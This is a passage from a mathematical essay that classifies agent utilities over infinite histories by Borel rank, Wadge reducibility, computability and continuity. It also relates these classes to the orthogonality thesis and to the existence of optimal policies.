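| Safety | every prefix is in $L$ | $\Pi_1$ |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in $L$ | $\Sigma_2$ |
| Recurrence, or response | infinitely many prefixes are in $L$ | $\Pi_2$ |

Every recurrence goal is $\Pi_2$. Conversely, every $\Pi_2$ goal is a recurrence goal. To see this, suppose that a goal is the intersection of open sets $O_1, O_2, \dots$. For each prefix, let the count be the largest $k$, up to the length of the prefix, such that the prefix guarantees all of $O_1, \dots, O_k$ (or zero if there is no such $k$). Let $L$ be the set of prefixes at which this count goes up. Along a history, the count goes up infinitely often exactly when the history lies in every $O_k$. Taking complements shows that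 every $\Sigma_2$ goal is a persistence goal.

Two more classes are obligation goals, which combine safety and guarantee goals with "and" and "or", and reactivity goals, which combine recurrence and persistence goals in the same way. "Green at exactly one step" is an obligation goal because it requires at least one green light, which is a guarantee goal, and at most one, which is a safety goal. Yang and colleagues count the finitary goals as a seventh class at the bottom of the hierarchy.

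*Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) cites a theorem by Chang, Manna and Pnueli that an LTL goal belongs to one of these classes exactly when some formula with the matching alternation of operators expresses it. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, so every LTL goal is a Boolean combination of second-level goals and therefore lies in both $\Sigma_3$ and $\Pi_3$.

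### What an observer can do at each level

The philosopher Kevin Kelly uses the same hierarchy to classify scientific hypotheses by how an inquirer could find out whether they are true. The data arrive one at a time forever, and a hypothesis is a set of data streams. *Verifiable* hypotheses are the open sets, and *refutable* hypotheses are the closed sets. *tol the topological connection*, a set of notes from Kelly's course at Carnegie Mellon, illustrates this with a running computer program. An observer who waits long enough will see the program halt if it ever does, but no amount of waiting can verify that it never will.

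A weaker kind of success allows the observer to change their mind. They answer yes or no after every prefix, and on every history the answers must eventually be right and stay right, though the observer may never know that this has happened. Kelly calls a hypothesis *decidable in the limit* if an observer can succeed in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces this tradition to Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. "Green at exactly one step" is decidable in the limit because the observer can answer no until the first green light, yes until the second, and no from then on.

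A goal is decidable in the limit exactly when it is in both $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$. If some rule's answers always settle on the correct one, the goal holds exactly when all but finitely many answers are yes, so it is $\Sigma_2$. It also holds exactly when infinitely many answers are yes, so it is $\Pi_2$.

For the other direction, suppose that the goal is a union of closed sets $F_1, F_2, \dots$ and that its complement is a union of closed sets $H_1, H_2, \dots$. The observer lists them as $F_1, H_1, F_2, H_2, \dots$. After each prefix, the observer finds the first set on the list that the prefix has not ruled out, and answers yes if it is an $F$ and no if it is an $H$. The true history lies in some set on the list. Each set before the first one that contains the history is closed, so some prefix rules it out. Once all these earlier sets are ruled out, the observer's choice never changes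 again, and the answer is right.

The matching notion for numerical utilities is *Baire class 1*. A utility $u$ is in this class if some sequence of continuous utilities converges to it on every history. Equivalently, there is a rule that guesses a number after every prefix, and its guesses converge to $u$ on every history. Such a rule puts $u$ in Baire class 1 because its guess after $n$ steps is a finite-horizon utility, which is continuous. Conversely, if continuous utilities converge to $u$, we can replace the $k$-th by a finite-horizon utility within $1/k$ of it. The rule guesses using these replacements, and starts using each one only after its horizon has passed.

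Every continuous utility is of Baire class 1, and its horizon function gives the observer an error bound in advance. Semicontinuous utilities are also of Baire class 1, because the upper or lower bounds $U_n$ and $L_n$ can serve as guesses. The utility "green at exactly one step" is of Baire class 1 too, although neither bound converges to it on every history. But if a utility of Baire class 1 is not continuous, the observer has no error bound that holds on every history and shrinks to zero.

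### Utilities that are discontinuous at every history

An earlier argument showed that every guessing rule for the long-run average fails if the light is switched each time the guess changes. A theorem that René Baire proved in 1899 gives a more general reason, because it implies that a utility of Baire class 1 must be continuous at some history.

To prove it, suppose the guesses $v_1, v_2, \dots$ converge to $u$ on every history, where $v_n$ depends only on the first $n$ steps. Fix $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $C_m$ be the set of histories on which all guesses from step $m$ onwards stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This set is closed, because any history outside it has two such guesses more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and a finite prefix determines both. Since the guesses converge, every history belongs to some $C_m$.

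At least one $C_m$ contains a whole cylinder set. If none did, the cylinder set of any prefix would contain a history outside $C_1$. Since $C_1$ is closed, some extension of that prefix would have a cylinder set entirely outside $C_1$. We could extend the prefix again so that its cylinder set also lay outside $C_2$, then $C_3$, and so on. The resulting infinite history would belong to no $C_m$, which is impossible.

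On a cylinder set inside $C_m$, every guess from step $m$ onwards is within $\varepsilon$ of $v_m$, and therefore so is $u$. If we extend the prefix to at least $m$ steps, $v_m$ is constant on the resulting cylinder set, so $u$ varies by at most $2\varepsilon$ there. We then repeat the argument inside this cylinder set with $\varepsilon/2$, then $\varepsilon/4$, and so on, lengthening the prefix each time. The prefixes determine a single history, and $u$ is continuous at that history.

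"Eventually always green", "green infinitely often" and the long-run average are prefix-independent utilities, so they are discontinuous at every history. By Baire's theorem, none of them is of Baire class 1, and no guessing rule converges to any of them on every history. Therefore "eventually always" is not $\Pi_2$ and "infinitely often" is not $\Sigma_2$, so no equivalent definition would lower their ranks.

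(Being continuous somewhere does not make a goal guessable. "Green at step 1, and infinitely often" is continuous at every history that starts with red, and guessing is as hopeless as before on the histories that start with green.)

Above this point an observer can still succeed on one side. Someone who simply reports the latest light settles on "green" exactly when the light is eventually always green. If it is not, the reports may settle on "red" or alternate for ever. Kelly calls this *verification in the limit*, and it is possible exactly for $\Sigma_2$ goals. *Refutation in the limit* is possible exactly for $\Pi_2$ goals. At the third level, the observer can report a degree of confidence. For "liminf average at least $c$", a suitable one is

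$$1 - \max(0,\; c - A_n),$$

which tends to 1 exactly when the goal holds. If the goal fails, the confidence falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, but it may come very close to 1 in between.

| Goals | What some rule achieves on every history | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Gives the right answer by a known step | Green for the first two steps |
| $\Sigma_1$ | Confirms the goal whenever it holds | Green at some time |
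| $\Pi_1$ | Refutes the goal whenever it fails | Green always |
| Both $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$ | Settles on the truth, at no known step | Green at exactly one step |
| $\Sigma_2$ | Settles on yes exactly when the goal holds | Eventually always green |
| $\Pi_2$ | Settles on no exactly when the goal fails | Green infinitely often |
| $\Pi_3$ | Confidence tends to 1 exactly when the goal holds | Liminf average at least $c$ |

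This table doesn't involve probability, which some philosophers consider a serious omission. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, attributes to Kelly the "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific method. The objection has some force for goals over histories. Suppose the observer knows the policy and the environment, and after each prefix computes the probability that the goal will hold. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, for every Borel goal, this probability converges to 1 if the goal holds and to 0 if it fails, except on a set of histories with probability zero.

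A high Borel rank therefore limits rules that must work on every history, but not an observer who has the right probabilities and accepts failure on a set of probability zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work in Kelly's tradition does cover hypotheses about probabilities and random samples.

### Games that never end

The Wadge hierarchy rests on a theorem about infinite games. In a *Gale–Stewart game*, two players take turns for ever, each choosing an element of a fixed set and knowing all earlier choices. Player I wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a payoff set that both players know from the start, and otherwise player II wins. For example, if player I chooses between pressing and waiting and player II chooses the colour of the light, each play is a history, and any yes-or-no goal can serve as the payoff set.

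A *winning strategy* specifies a move for a player in every position and wins against all possible replies. At most one of the two players can have one, and the game is *determined* if either does. We can prove that every finite game without draws is determined by working backwards from the final positions, but this proof doesn't work for infinite games because they have no final positions.

David Gale and F. M. Stewart proved in 1953 that the game is determined if the payoff set is open or closed. Suppose the payoff set is open and player I has no winning strategy. Then whatever player I does first, player II has a reply after which player I still has no winning strategy. (Otherwise player I could win by starting with that move.) Player II makes such a reply at every turn. If the play still ended up in the payoff set, some prefix would guarantee this, because the set is open. Player I would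 then win from that position with any moves, which contradicts player II's choice of replies. So player II wins. For a closed payoff set, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

Donald Martin extended the theorem to all Borel payoff sets in 1975. His proof is much harder, which was unavoidable, since Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that any proof must repeatedly use the axiom of replacement, a principle of set theory that most of mathematics hardly needs. The theorem can fail for payoff sets that are not Borel, because the axiom of choice yields some for which neither player has a winning strategy. All the goals discussed so far are Borel.

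### The Wadge game

William Wadge worked out his way of comparing goals in the early 1970s. Given two goals $A$ and $B$, two players build two separate infinite histories, $x$ and $y$:

1. Player I chooses the first step of $x$.
2. Player II, having seen it, either chooses the first step of $y$ or passes.
3. Player I chooses the next step of $x$, and may not pass.
4. Player II either adds the next step of $y$ or passes, and the play goes on like this for ever.

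Player II may pass as often as they like, but loses if $y$ remains finite. If $y$ is infinite, player II wins when $x$ meets $A$ and $y$ meets $B$, or when neither goal is met. Otherwise player I wins.

Passing lets player II see more of $x$ before choosing the next light of $y$. Let $A$ be "green at step 2" and $B$ be "green at step 1". Player II passes once, copies the second light of $x$ as the first light of $y$, and wins. Without the pass, player II must choose the first light of $y$ before seeing the second light of $x$, and player I can then choose the opposite colour.

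Player II has a winning strategy exactly when there is a continuous function $f$ from histories to histories such that $x$ meets $A$ exactly when $f(x)$ meets $B$. Such a function is called a *Wadge reduction* of $A$ to $B$. A winning strategy gives a reduction by turning each history $x$ into a history $f(x)$. This function is continuous because player II fixes the first $n$ steps of $f(x)$ after seeing only finitely many steps of $x$. Conversely, given a reduction $f$, player II can win by passing until the steps of $x$ so far determine the next step of $f(x)$, and then playing that step.

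If $f$ reduces $A$ to $B$, then $A$ belongs to every Borel level that contains $B$. When $B$ is open and $x$ meets $A$, some prefix of $f(x)$ guarantees $B$, and the finitely many steps of $x$ that produced this prefix guarantee $A$, so $A$ is open as well. The same holds for closed sets, and then for every higher level, because preimages under $f$ preserve unions and intersections. A guessing rule for $B$ also gives one for $A$, because an observer can translate the prefix and apply the rule for $B$ to the result.

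For this reason the Wadge order can separate goals of the same Borel rank. An observer who first answers no may need to change their mind twice for "green at exactly one step" and four times for "green at exactly one or exactly three steps". The second goal therefore does not reduce to the first.

*Wadge's lemma* states that for any two Borel goals $A$ and $B$, either $A$ reduces to $B$ or the complement of $B$ reduces to $A$. The winning condition of their Wadge game is Borel, so by Martin's theorem one of the players has a winning strategy. If player II has one, then $A$ reduces to $B$. If player I has one, it turns the steps of $y$ into the steps of a history $x$ that meets $A$ exactly when $y$ fails $B$, so the complement of $B$ reduces to $A$.

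The lemma puts the Borel goals almost in a single line. Two goals are equivalent if each reduces to the other, and if neither reduces to the other, each is equivalent to the other's complement. For example, neither of "eventually always green" and "green infinitely often" reduces to the other. Martin and Leonard Monk showed that the order has no infinite descending chains, so one can number its positions from the bottom up, using infinite ordinals after the whole numbers.

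### From "infinitely often" to a long-run average

The following translator reduces "green infinitely often" to "limsup average at least 1", a goal about the share of 1s in a stream of 0s and 1s. The translator writes a 0 for each red light. For the $k$-th green light, it writes at least one 1 and keeps writing 1s until they make up at least $1 - 2^{-k}$ of everything written so far.

Suppose the lights are red, green, red, red, green. The first two produce 0 and 1, so half of the output is ones, as $k = 1$ requires. The next two red lights add two zeros. The second green light requires a 3/4 share of ones. The output now has three zeros, so it needs nine ones, and the translator adds eight to the one already there.

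If the light is green infinitely often, the share of ones reaches $1 - 2^{-k}$ for every $k$, so its limsup is 1. If the light is green only finitely often, the output ends in zeros, and the share tends to 0. Bursts of a fixed length would not work, because if the light were green only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the share of ones would tend to 0 even though the light is green infinitely often.

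In the Wadge game, player II can add only one symbol per turn, so player II queues the symbols in a burst and plays them one at a time while player I moves on. Every step of $x$ adds at least one symbol to the queue, so player II never has to pass.

A translator also exists in the other direction. After reading each zero or one, it shows a green light if the share of ones so far is at least $1 - 1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of green lights it has already shown, and a red light otherwise. It shows infinitely many green lights exactly when the limsup of this share is 1. The two goals are therefore Wadge equivalent, although only one of them involves an average.

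### From "eventually always" to a discounted return

No translator reduces "eventually always green" to "discounted return at least $c$". A discounted return with bounded rewards is continuous, so the histories on which it is at least $c$ form a closed set. Any goal that reduces to a closed set is itself closed, and "eventually always green" is not closed.

Player I can exploit this to win the Wadge game. Player I shows red lights for as long as player II's history could still reach a return of $c$. If some prefix of that history rules this out, player I switches permanently to green, so $x$ is eventually always green while $y$ misses the threshold. If no prefix rules it out, $y$ reaches $c$, because the set of histories that do so is closed, but $x$ is always red.

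Replacing "at least $c$" by "above $c$" does not help player II. The set is then open, and player I shows green lights until a prefix of $y$ guarantees a return above $c$, and red ones afterwards. Both strategies work against any continuous utility. (They rule out a translation of histories, which leaves open whether some discounted reward leads an agent to the same best policies in a particular environment.)

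### The long-run average needs the third level

The three quantifiers for "liminf average at least $c$" show only that the goal is at most $\Pi_3$. To show that it is no simpler, one proves that it is *complete* for $\Pi_3$, meaning that it is $\Pi_3$ and every $\Pi_3$ goal reduces to it. If a complete goal were also $\Sigma_3$, every $\Pi_3$ goal would be $\Sigma_3$, but some are not. Airey and colleagues define a complete goal as one that is $\Pi_3$ but not $\Sigma_3$. The two definitions agree for Borel goals on infinite histories, by Wadge's lemma.

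Chatterjee and colleagues state that the liminf average is complete for $\Pi_3$, citing an earlier paper by Chatterjee. A direct proof requires two translators.

The first translator reduces any $\Pi_3$ goal to a standard example, the set of sequences of natural numbers in which each number occurs only finitely often. *A positional $\Pi^0_3$-complete objective* (Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove, 2024) also uses this example, and *Descriptive properties of the type of an irrational number* (2023) uses it in an equivalent form, as the set of sequences that tend to infinity. A $\Pi_3$ goal is an intersection of $\Sigma_2$ goals $A_1, A_2, \dots$. Each $A_m$ is a persistence goal, so it has a set $L_m$ of good prefixes and holds when all but finitely many prefixes are in $L_m$. After reading $n$ steps, the translator writes every number $m \le n$ for which the current prefix is not in $L_m$, and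 then writes $n$ so that the output never stops. A number $m$ then occurs infinitely often exactly when the history fails $A_m$.

The second translator turns numbers into lights. For each number $k$ it shows at least one green light, and continues with green until the share of red so far is below $1/(k+2)$. Then it shows red until that share is at least $1/(k+2)$ again. The numbers 0, 1, 2 produce

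$$\text{GR}\quad \text{GGR}\quad \text{GGGGR},$$

and the share of red at the end of the three blocks is 1/2, 2/5 and 3/10. If the numbers tend to infinity, these peaks tend to 0 and the average of green tends to 1. If some $k$ occurs infinitely often, the share of red returns to $1/(k+2)$ or more infinitely often, so the liminf average of green is at most $1 - 1/(k+2)$. The liminf average is therefore at least 1 exactly when every number occurs finitely often. A similar construction works for every threshold $c$ between 0 and 1, except 0 itself, which every history meets.

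Airey and colleagues explain that such a result is valuable because it rules out any future theorem that would describe the same set more simply. They find the same asymmetry between liminf and limsup in number theory, where they study the *noise* of a sequence of digits. This is roughly the long-run share of digits that every rule based on a fixed window of neighbouring digits gets wrong. The set of sequences with lower noise at least $s$, which uses the liminf, is complete for $\Pi_3$, while the set with upper noise at least $s$, which uses the limsup, is complete for $\Pi_2$.

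A goal with a high rank is not necessarily hard to pursue. Casares and colleagues prove that the goal "the running total of the rewards tends to infinity" is also complete for $\Pi_3$, yet a player who can force it in a game on a graph can do so by looking only at the current position.

### Goals that a finite automaton can recognise

Many goals in engineering are *ω-regular*, which means that a finite automaton can recognise them. The automaton reads the history, and the set of states it visits infinitely often determines whether the goal holds. All LTL goals are ω-regular. Casares and colleagues recall that every ω-regular goal is in both $\Sigma_3$ and $\Pi_3$, so the liminf average is not ω-regular, as Chatterjee and colleagues also conclude. *Concurrent games with tail objectives* notes that some prefix-independent goals are not ω-regular.

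An algorithm can find the rank of any ω-regular goal. In 1969, Lawrence Landweber gave a test based on the loops of a deterministic automaton, where a loop is a set of states that the automaton can visit infinitely often together. The goal is $\Pi_2$ exactly when every loop that contains an accepting loop is also accepting. For example, an automaton can have the two states "last light green" and "last light red". For "eventually always green", the green state alone is an accepting loop, but the two states together form a rejecting loop, so the goal is not $\Pi_2$. For "infinitely often green", both of these loops are accepting, so the goal is $\Pi_2$.

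In 1979 Klaus Wagner described the whole Wadge order on the ω-regular goals. An algorithm can compute a goal's exact position in this order from an automaton that recognizes the goal, and can therefore decide whether one ω-regular goal reduces to another.

A goal can have a low rank without being ω-regular. "Limsup average at least 1" is Wadge-equivalent to "green infinitely often", which the two-state automaton recognises, but no finite automaton recognises the average goal. Two ω-regular goals are equal if they agree on every history that ends in a repeating pattern. On such histories the long-run average is 1 exactly when the pattern is all green, so if the average goal were ω-regular, it would equal "eventually always green". But a light that is red only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a long-run average of 1 and never stays green. The translator with the bursts works despite this because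 it can count its zeros without limit, which a finite automaton cannot do.

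## Computable utilities and short descriptions

A finite automaton cannot count without limit, but a computer program with unlimited memory can. The program must still produce its output after reading finitely many steps of a history, so every computable utility is continuous. The converse is false because some continuous utilities depend on facts that no program can compute.

### Programs with infinite inputs

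Computability theory began with functions of natural numbers, whose inputs are finite. Klaus Weihrauch's version for infinite sequences uses *Type-2 machines*. A Type-2 machine is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with an infinite sequence on its input tape, a working tape, and an output tape on which it can write each cell only once. It may run for ever. *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) defends the model against the objection that infinite computations are unrealistic. Since the machine cannot revise its output, whatever it has written by any finite time is a final part of the answer.

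To compute a utility $u$, Yang and colleagues require the machine to read a history $h$ and write an endless list of rational numbers $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$ with

$$|u(h) - q_n| \le 2^{-n}.$$

The utility is *computable* if a single program, given any history $h$ and any $n$, returns $q_n$ in finite time.

Requiring a program to print decimal digits would be too strict. With γ = 1/2, the scaled discounted count of green lights is $\sum 2^{-t} g_t$. If the light repeats the pattern red, red, green, green for ever, the count is exactly 0.2. After any prefix of this history, the final count may still be slightly below or slightly above 0.2, so a program could never safely print the first digit after the decimal point. It can, however, print approximations such as "0.2, to within 0.001".

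### Every computable utility is continuous

Suppose a program computes $u$, and run it on a history $h$ until it returns $q_n$. By then it has read only finitely many steps, say the first $k$. On any other history $h'$ with the same first $k$ steps, the program does exactly the same things and returns the same $q_n$. Both utilities are within $2^{-n}$ of this number, so

$$|u(h) - u(h')| \le 2 \cdot 2^{-n}.$$

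We can make the right-hand side as small as we like by choosing $n$ large enough, so $u$ is continuous at $h$. *Complete Multi-Representations of Sets in a Computable Measure Space* (2010) credits this result to Grzegorczyk, stating it for computable functions on strings.

The proof also shows how a program for a discontinuous utility must fail. Suppose a program is meant to compute "green at some time", and it is run on the always-red history with an allowed error of 1/4. It must return a number no greater than 1/4 after some number of steps $k$. If the light instead turns green at time $k+1$, the program returns the same number, although the utility is 1.

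### Finding the horizon by search

The proof allows $k$ to depend on the history. Since each step has finitely many possibilities, the earlier theorem guarantees a common horizon for every error ε, and Yang and colleagues give a procedure that finds one. It needs nothing except the program for $u$:

1. Choose $n$ so that $2^{-n} \le \varepsilon/2$, and start with $H = 1$.
2. Run the program for $q_n$ on every prefix of length $H$.
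3. If any run tries to read step $H+1$, increase $H$ by 1 and go back to the previous step.
4. If every run finishes without doing so, return $H$.

Two histories with the same first $H$ steps then have the same $q_n$, so their utilities differ by at most ε. The search always ends. Otherwise there would be prefixes of every length on which the program needs to read more steps, and by König's lemma some history would have only such prefixes. On that history the program would never return $q_n$, which contradicts the assumption that it computes $u$.

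(The published pseudocode has a slip. It sets $n$ to $\log_2 \varepsilon$ rounded up, which for ε = 0.01 is −6 and would permit errors of up to 64. The right choice is $n = 8$. The theorem is unaffected.)

Suppose a program approximates the discounted count with γ = 1/2 by reading $n$ steps and adding up the weights of the green ones. If ε = 1/4, then $n = 3$. The runs with $H = 1$ and $H = 2$ stop early because the program tries to read another step, and with $H = 3$ all 64 runs finish. Two steps are enough for an error of 1/4, but the search returns 3 because its answer depends on how much the program reads as well as on the utility.

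The search is also too slow to use in practice. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a program of the same kind reads 53 steps, and there are about $8 \times 10^{31}$ prefixes of that length. The formula for discounted sums gives the 44-step horizon immediately. The search matters because it works for every computable utility, and Yang and colleagues use it in their theorem about learning.

Once the search has found $H$, a program can also print a table with one approximate score for each prefix of length $H$. So a utility is computable exactly when a single program can take any ε and print a finite table accurate to within ε on every history. Continuity requires only that such a table exist for each ε.

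### A continuous utility that no program computes

In an earlier example, a green light at step $t$ earned $2^{-t}$ only if the $t$-th program in a list eventually halts. Let the list contain all programs that need no input, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the $t$-th one halts and 0 if it runs for ever. This *halting utility* is then

$$u(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} c_t\, g_t.$$

It is continuous because its weights $2^{-t}c_t$ have a finite sum.

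If some program computed $u$, we could use it to find out whether any given program halts. The history that is green at step $t$ and red at every other step has utility $2^{-t}$ if the $t$-th program halts and 0 if it does not. An approximation with an error of at most $2^{-t-2}$ distinguishes these two values.

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If a program $T$ could tell whether any given program halts on any given input, we could use $T$ to write a program $D$ that reads the text of a program $P$ and halts exactly when $P$ would run for ever on its own text. Given its own text, $D$ would then halt exactly when it runs for ever, which is impossible. The result also holds for programs without input, because a programmer can write the input into the program.

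Each finite-horizon approximation of $u$ is a finite table. For a horizon of 20 steps, twenty values of $c_t$ determine the table, so a program that contains those values can print it. Such a program exists for every horizon, but no single program produces the tables for all horizons. Some of the values would settle famous questions. For example, one program in the list searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false.

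The obstacle here is missing information, which an *oracle* can supply. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers questions about some fixed infinite list of facts. With an oracle for the values $c_t$, a program can easily compute $u$. An oracle can also store a horizon and a table for every error, so every continuous utility is computable with a suitable oracle. But no oracle helps with "eventually always green", because a program that consults one has still read only a finite prefix of the history when it answers. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* reaches the same conclusion for discontinuous functions in general.

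### Programs that approximate from one side

Wyeth and Hutter call a utility *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce, for each history, an increasing sequence of numbers that converges to that history's utility. The program need not indicate how close the sequence is to its limit. A utility is *upper semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from above in the same way.

Every lower semicomputable utility is lower semicontinuous. When the program that approximates the utility from below outputs a number, it has read only finitely many steps of the history, so the number is a lower bound on the utility of every history with the same prefix. The worst-case bound $L_n$ is therefore at least as high as that number once $n$ is large enough. Since the program's outputs converge to the utility, $L_n$ does too. By the same argument, every upper semicomputable utility is upper semicontinuous.

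| Utility | Program from below | Program from above | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted count, γ = 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halting utility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green at some time | Yes | No | No |
| Green always | No | Yes | No |
| Green infinitely often | No | No | No |

A program can approximate the halting utility from below by running the first $k$ programs for $k$ steps each and counting only the green lights whose programs have already halted. This count increases towards the utility as $k$ grows. If another program approximated the same utility from above, we could run both until their outputs were less than $2^{-n}$ apart, which would give the utility to within $2^{-n}$. A utility is therefore computable exactly when programs can approximate it from both above and below.

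Wyeth and Hutter remark in one theorem that a lower semicomputable utility is "hence continuous". This is too strong. "Green at some time" is a counterexample, and so is their own discontinuous example, the utility of $1 - 1/t$ for a first press at step $t$. The latter is lower semicomputable because a program can report 0 until the first press and the exact value afterwards.

### Computing an expectation instead

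An agent may not need to compute the utility of a history. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski discusses an agent that gets 10 if it pushes a button at least once and −10 if it never does. This utility is easy to state but discontinuous, and therefore uncomputable. Demski argues that the agent needs only its expected utility, which it can update as it goes along.

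The same is true of "green at some time". Suppose that the agent gives probability $2^{-(t+1)}$ to a first green light at step $t$, and probability 1/2 to no green light ever. After $n$ red lights, the probability that one will still come is

$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-(n+1)} + 1/2} = \frac{1}{2^n + 1}.$$

It starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 after one, two and three red lights. It is also the expected utility, and can be computed with simple arithmetic.

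The calculation is easy because the agent's beliefs are simple. Suppose instead that the machine secretly picks the $k$-th program in the list with probability $2^{-k}$, runs it, and shows a green light at step $t$ if the program halts after exactly $t$ steps. A program can compute the probability of any prefix of lights to any accuracy. But the probability that a green light ever appears is $\sum 2^{-k}c_k$, where $c_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th program halts and 0 otherwise. The binary digits of this number are the values $c_k$, so no program can compute it. By contrast, if the utility is continuous and computable, a program can compute its expectation to any chosen accuracy by finding a horizon for that accuracy and summing over the finitely many prefixes of that length.

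### Short descriptions and long ones

"Eventually always green" takes three words, yet no finite prefix gives a useful estimate of it. The length of a description and the possibility of approximation are independent:

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Discounted count of green lights | Eventually always green |
| Long description | A table of arbitrary scores for the first 20 steps | Half the score from that table plus half the score for "eventually always green" |

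Suppose the table assigns each 20-step prefix a score of 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. It has $4^{20}$ one-bit entries, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ bits (137 gigabytes). Anyone with the table knows the score exactly after 20 steps. For the mixture in the last cell, the table determines only half of the utility. No finite number of steps determines the rest, so the best worst-case error never falls below 1/4.

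The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a finite object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the object and halts. Almost every table of $m$ coin tosses has a complexity close to $m$ bits. There are $2^m$ such tables but fewer than $2^{m-10}$ programs shorter than $m - 10$ bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the table.

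The natural measure of a computable utility's complexity is the length of the shortest program that evaluates it. "Eventually always green" has no such program. Its defining formula, $\liminf g_t$, is very short, but the formula's length measures only how much text it takes to state the goal in some mathematical language. The halting utility, which is continuous, also has a short formula, but that formula gives no method for computing the utility's weights.

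The prior in AIXI counts a different kind of description. Wyeth and Hutter give an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K$ is a version of Kolmogorov complexity, and they include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A short description there is a short program that does some of the work. (AIXI's choices are uncomputable all the same.)

### What the orthogonality thesis concedes

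The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's (2012) claim, in *The Superintelligent Will*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). He claims only that such agents are logically possible, and he allows for some "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is integrated with its decision-making, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

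In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower version. His version excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. Examples of the second kind are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. The remaining goals have "feasible complexity". Armstrong allows impossible goals, since an agent could try to disprove a basic law of logic.

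These concessions about complexity apply to the bottom row of the table above, if the arbitrary table listed there is large enough. They apply equally to continuous and discontinuous goals. "Eventually always green" takes almost no memory to store or time to look up, so on a plain reading neither author excludes it. Neither text discusses continuity or infinite histories.

Some of Armstrong's supporting arguments do require more of a goal than a short description. He pairs any "measurable" goal with a reward signal that pays the agent for reaching the states of the world the goal specifies. He also imagines an AI in which one component checks whether the goal is being met and punishes the rest if it isn't. Both designs could handle "green at some time" by responding to the first green light, but a checking component could never confirm or refute "eventually always green". Armstrong sets aside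 the subtleties of measuring a goal, so it is unclear whether he would call "eventually always green" measurable. He also considers agents built around an explicit utility function, and he puts no condition on that function.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a later statement of the thesis, comes closest to a concession about discontinuous goals. It describes a strong form on which pursuing a goal brings no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". If tractability means being able to compute the score of a history, this exempts every discontinuous goal and the halting utility. But Yudkowsky's illustration suggests that it means being able to work out how to achieve the goal. He imagines an alien who pays people for each paperclip they make, and observes that they would have no special trouble working out how to make many. In this sense, "eventually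 always green" is tractable for an agent that knows that pressing the button keeps the light green.

Bostrom's example of an unusual final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely. One could formalise this goal as a discounted count of correct digits, which is continuous, or as the requirement that every digit eventually appears, which is discontinuous because the agent might stop after any prefix. He does not choose between the two, so the example does not show whether he meant the thesis to include discontinuous goals.

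## Existence of a best policy

An agent with a fixed goal sometimes has no best policy, because the values of the available policies can come arbitrarily close to an upper bound that none of them reaches. This cannot happen if the utility is continuous and the agent has finitely many actions and observations.

### A limit of good policies

We start with *deterministic* policies, which pick one action in every situation instead of giving each action a probability. Before step $t$ the agent has seen $t-1$ lights. Its policy fixes its earlier actions, so it can be in $2^{t-1}$ situations. A plan for the first three steps therefore names 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions, and there are $2^7 = 128$ such plans. For ten steps there are $2^{1023}$ plans, but the proof only requires the number to be finite.

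Two policies with the same plan for the first $n$ steps give every prefix $s$ of length $n$ the same probability. Once $s$ has occurred, the expected utility lies between $m(s)$ and $M(s)$ under either policy. If $n$ is the horizon for an error ε, these bounds differ by at most ε, so the values of the two policies also differ by at most ε. The value is therefore a continuous function of the policy, where two policies are close if they share a long initial plan.

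Let $V^*$ be the supremum of the values of deterministic policies, and choose policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that $\pi_k$ has value at least $V^* - 1/k$. There are finitely many plans of each length, so the step-by-step choice from the proof of König's lemma gives a policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every $n$, infinitely many of the $\pi_k$ have the same $n$-step plan as $\pi^*$. By continuity, $\pi^*$ has value at least $V^* - 1/k - \varepsilon$ for arbitrarily large $k$ and arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, so its value is $V^*$. In topological terms, the deterministic policies form a compact space, and a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum.

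Randomising doesn't help. An agent that tosses coins could toss them all before the first step, write down the results, and then follow a deterministic policy. The value of a random policy is thus an average of the values of deterministic policies, so it is at most $V^*$.

A best policy may not exist when the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose that at the first step the agent names any positive whole number $k$ and receives a utility of $1 - 1/k$. This utility is bounded, and it is continuous because it depends only on the first step, but no policy is best because naming a larger number always gives a higher utility.

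The policy $\pi^*$ is also optimal if the utility is only upper semicontinuous. Let $V_n(\pi)$ be the expectation of the upper bound $U_n$ under a policy π. It depends only on the plan for the first $n$ steps and is never less than the policy's value $V(\pi)$. For infinitely many $k$, then,

$$V_n(\pi^*) = V_n(\pi_k) \ge V(\pi_k) \ge V^* - \tfrac{1}{k},$$

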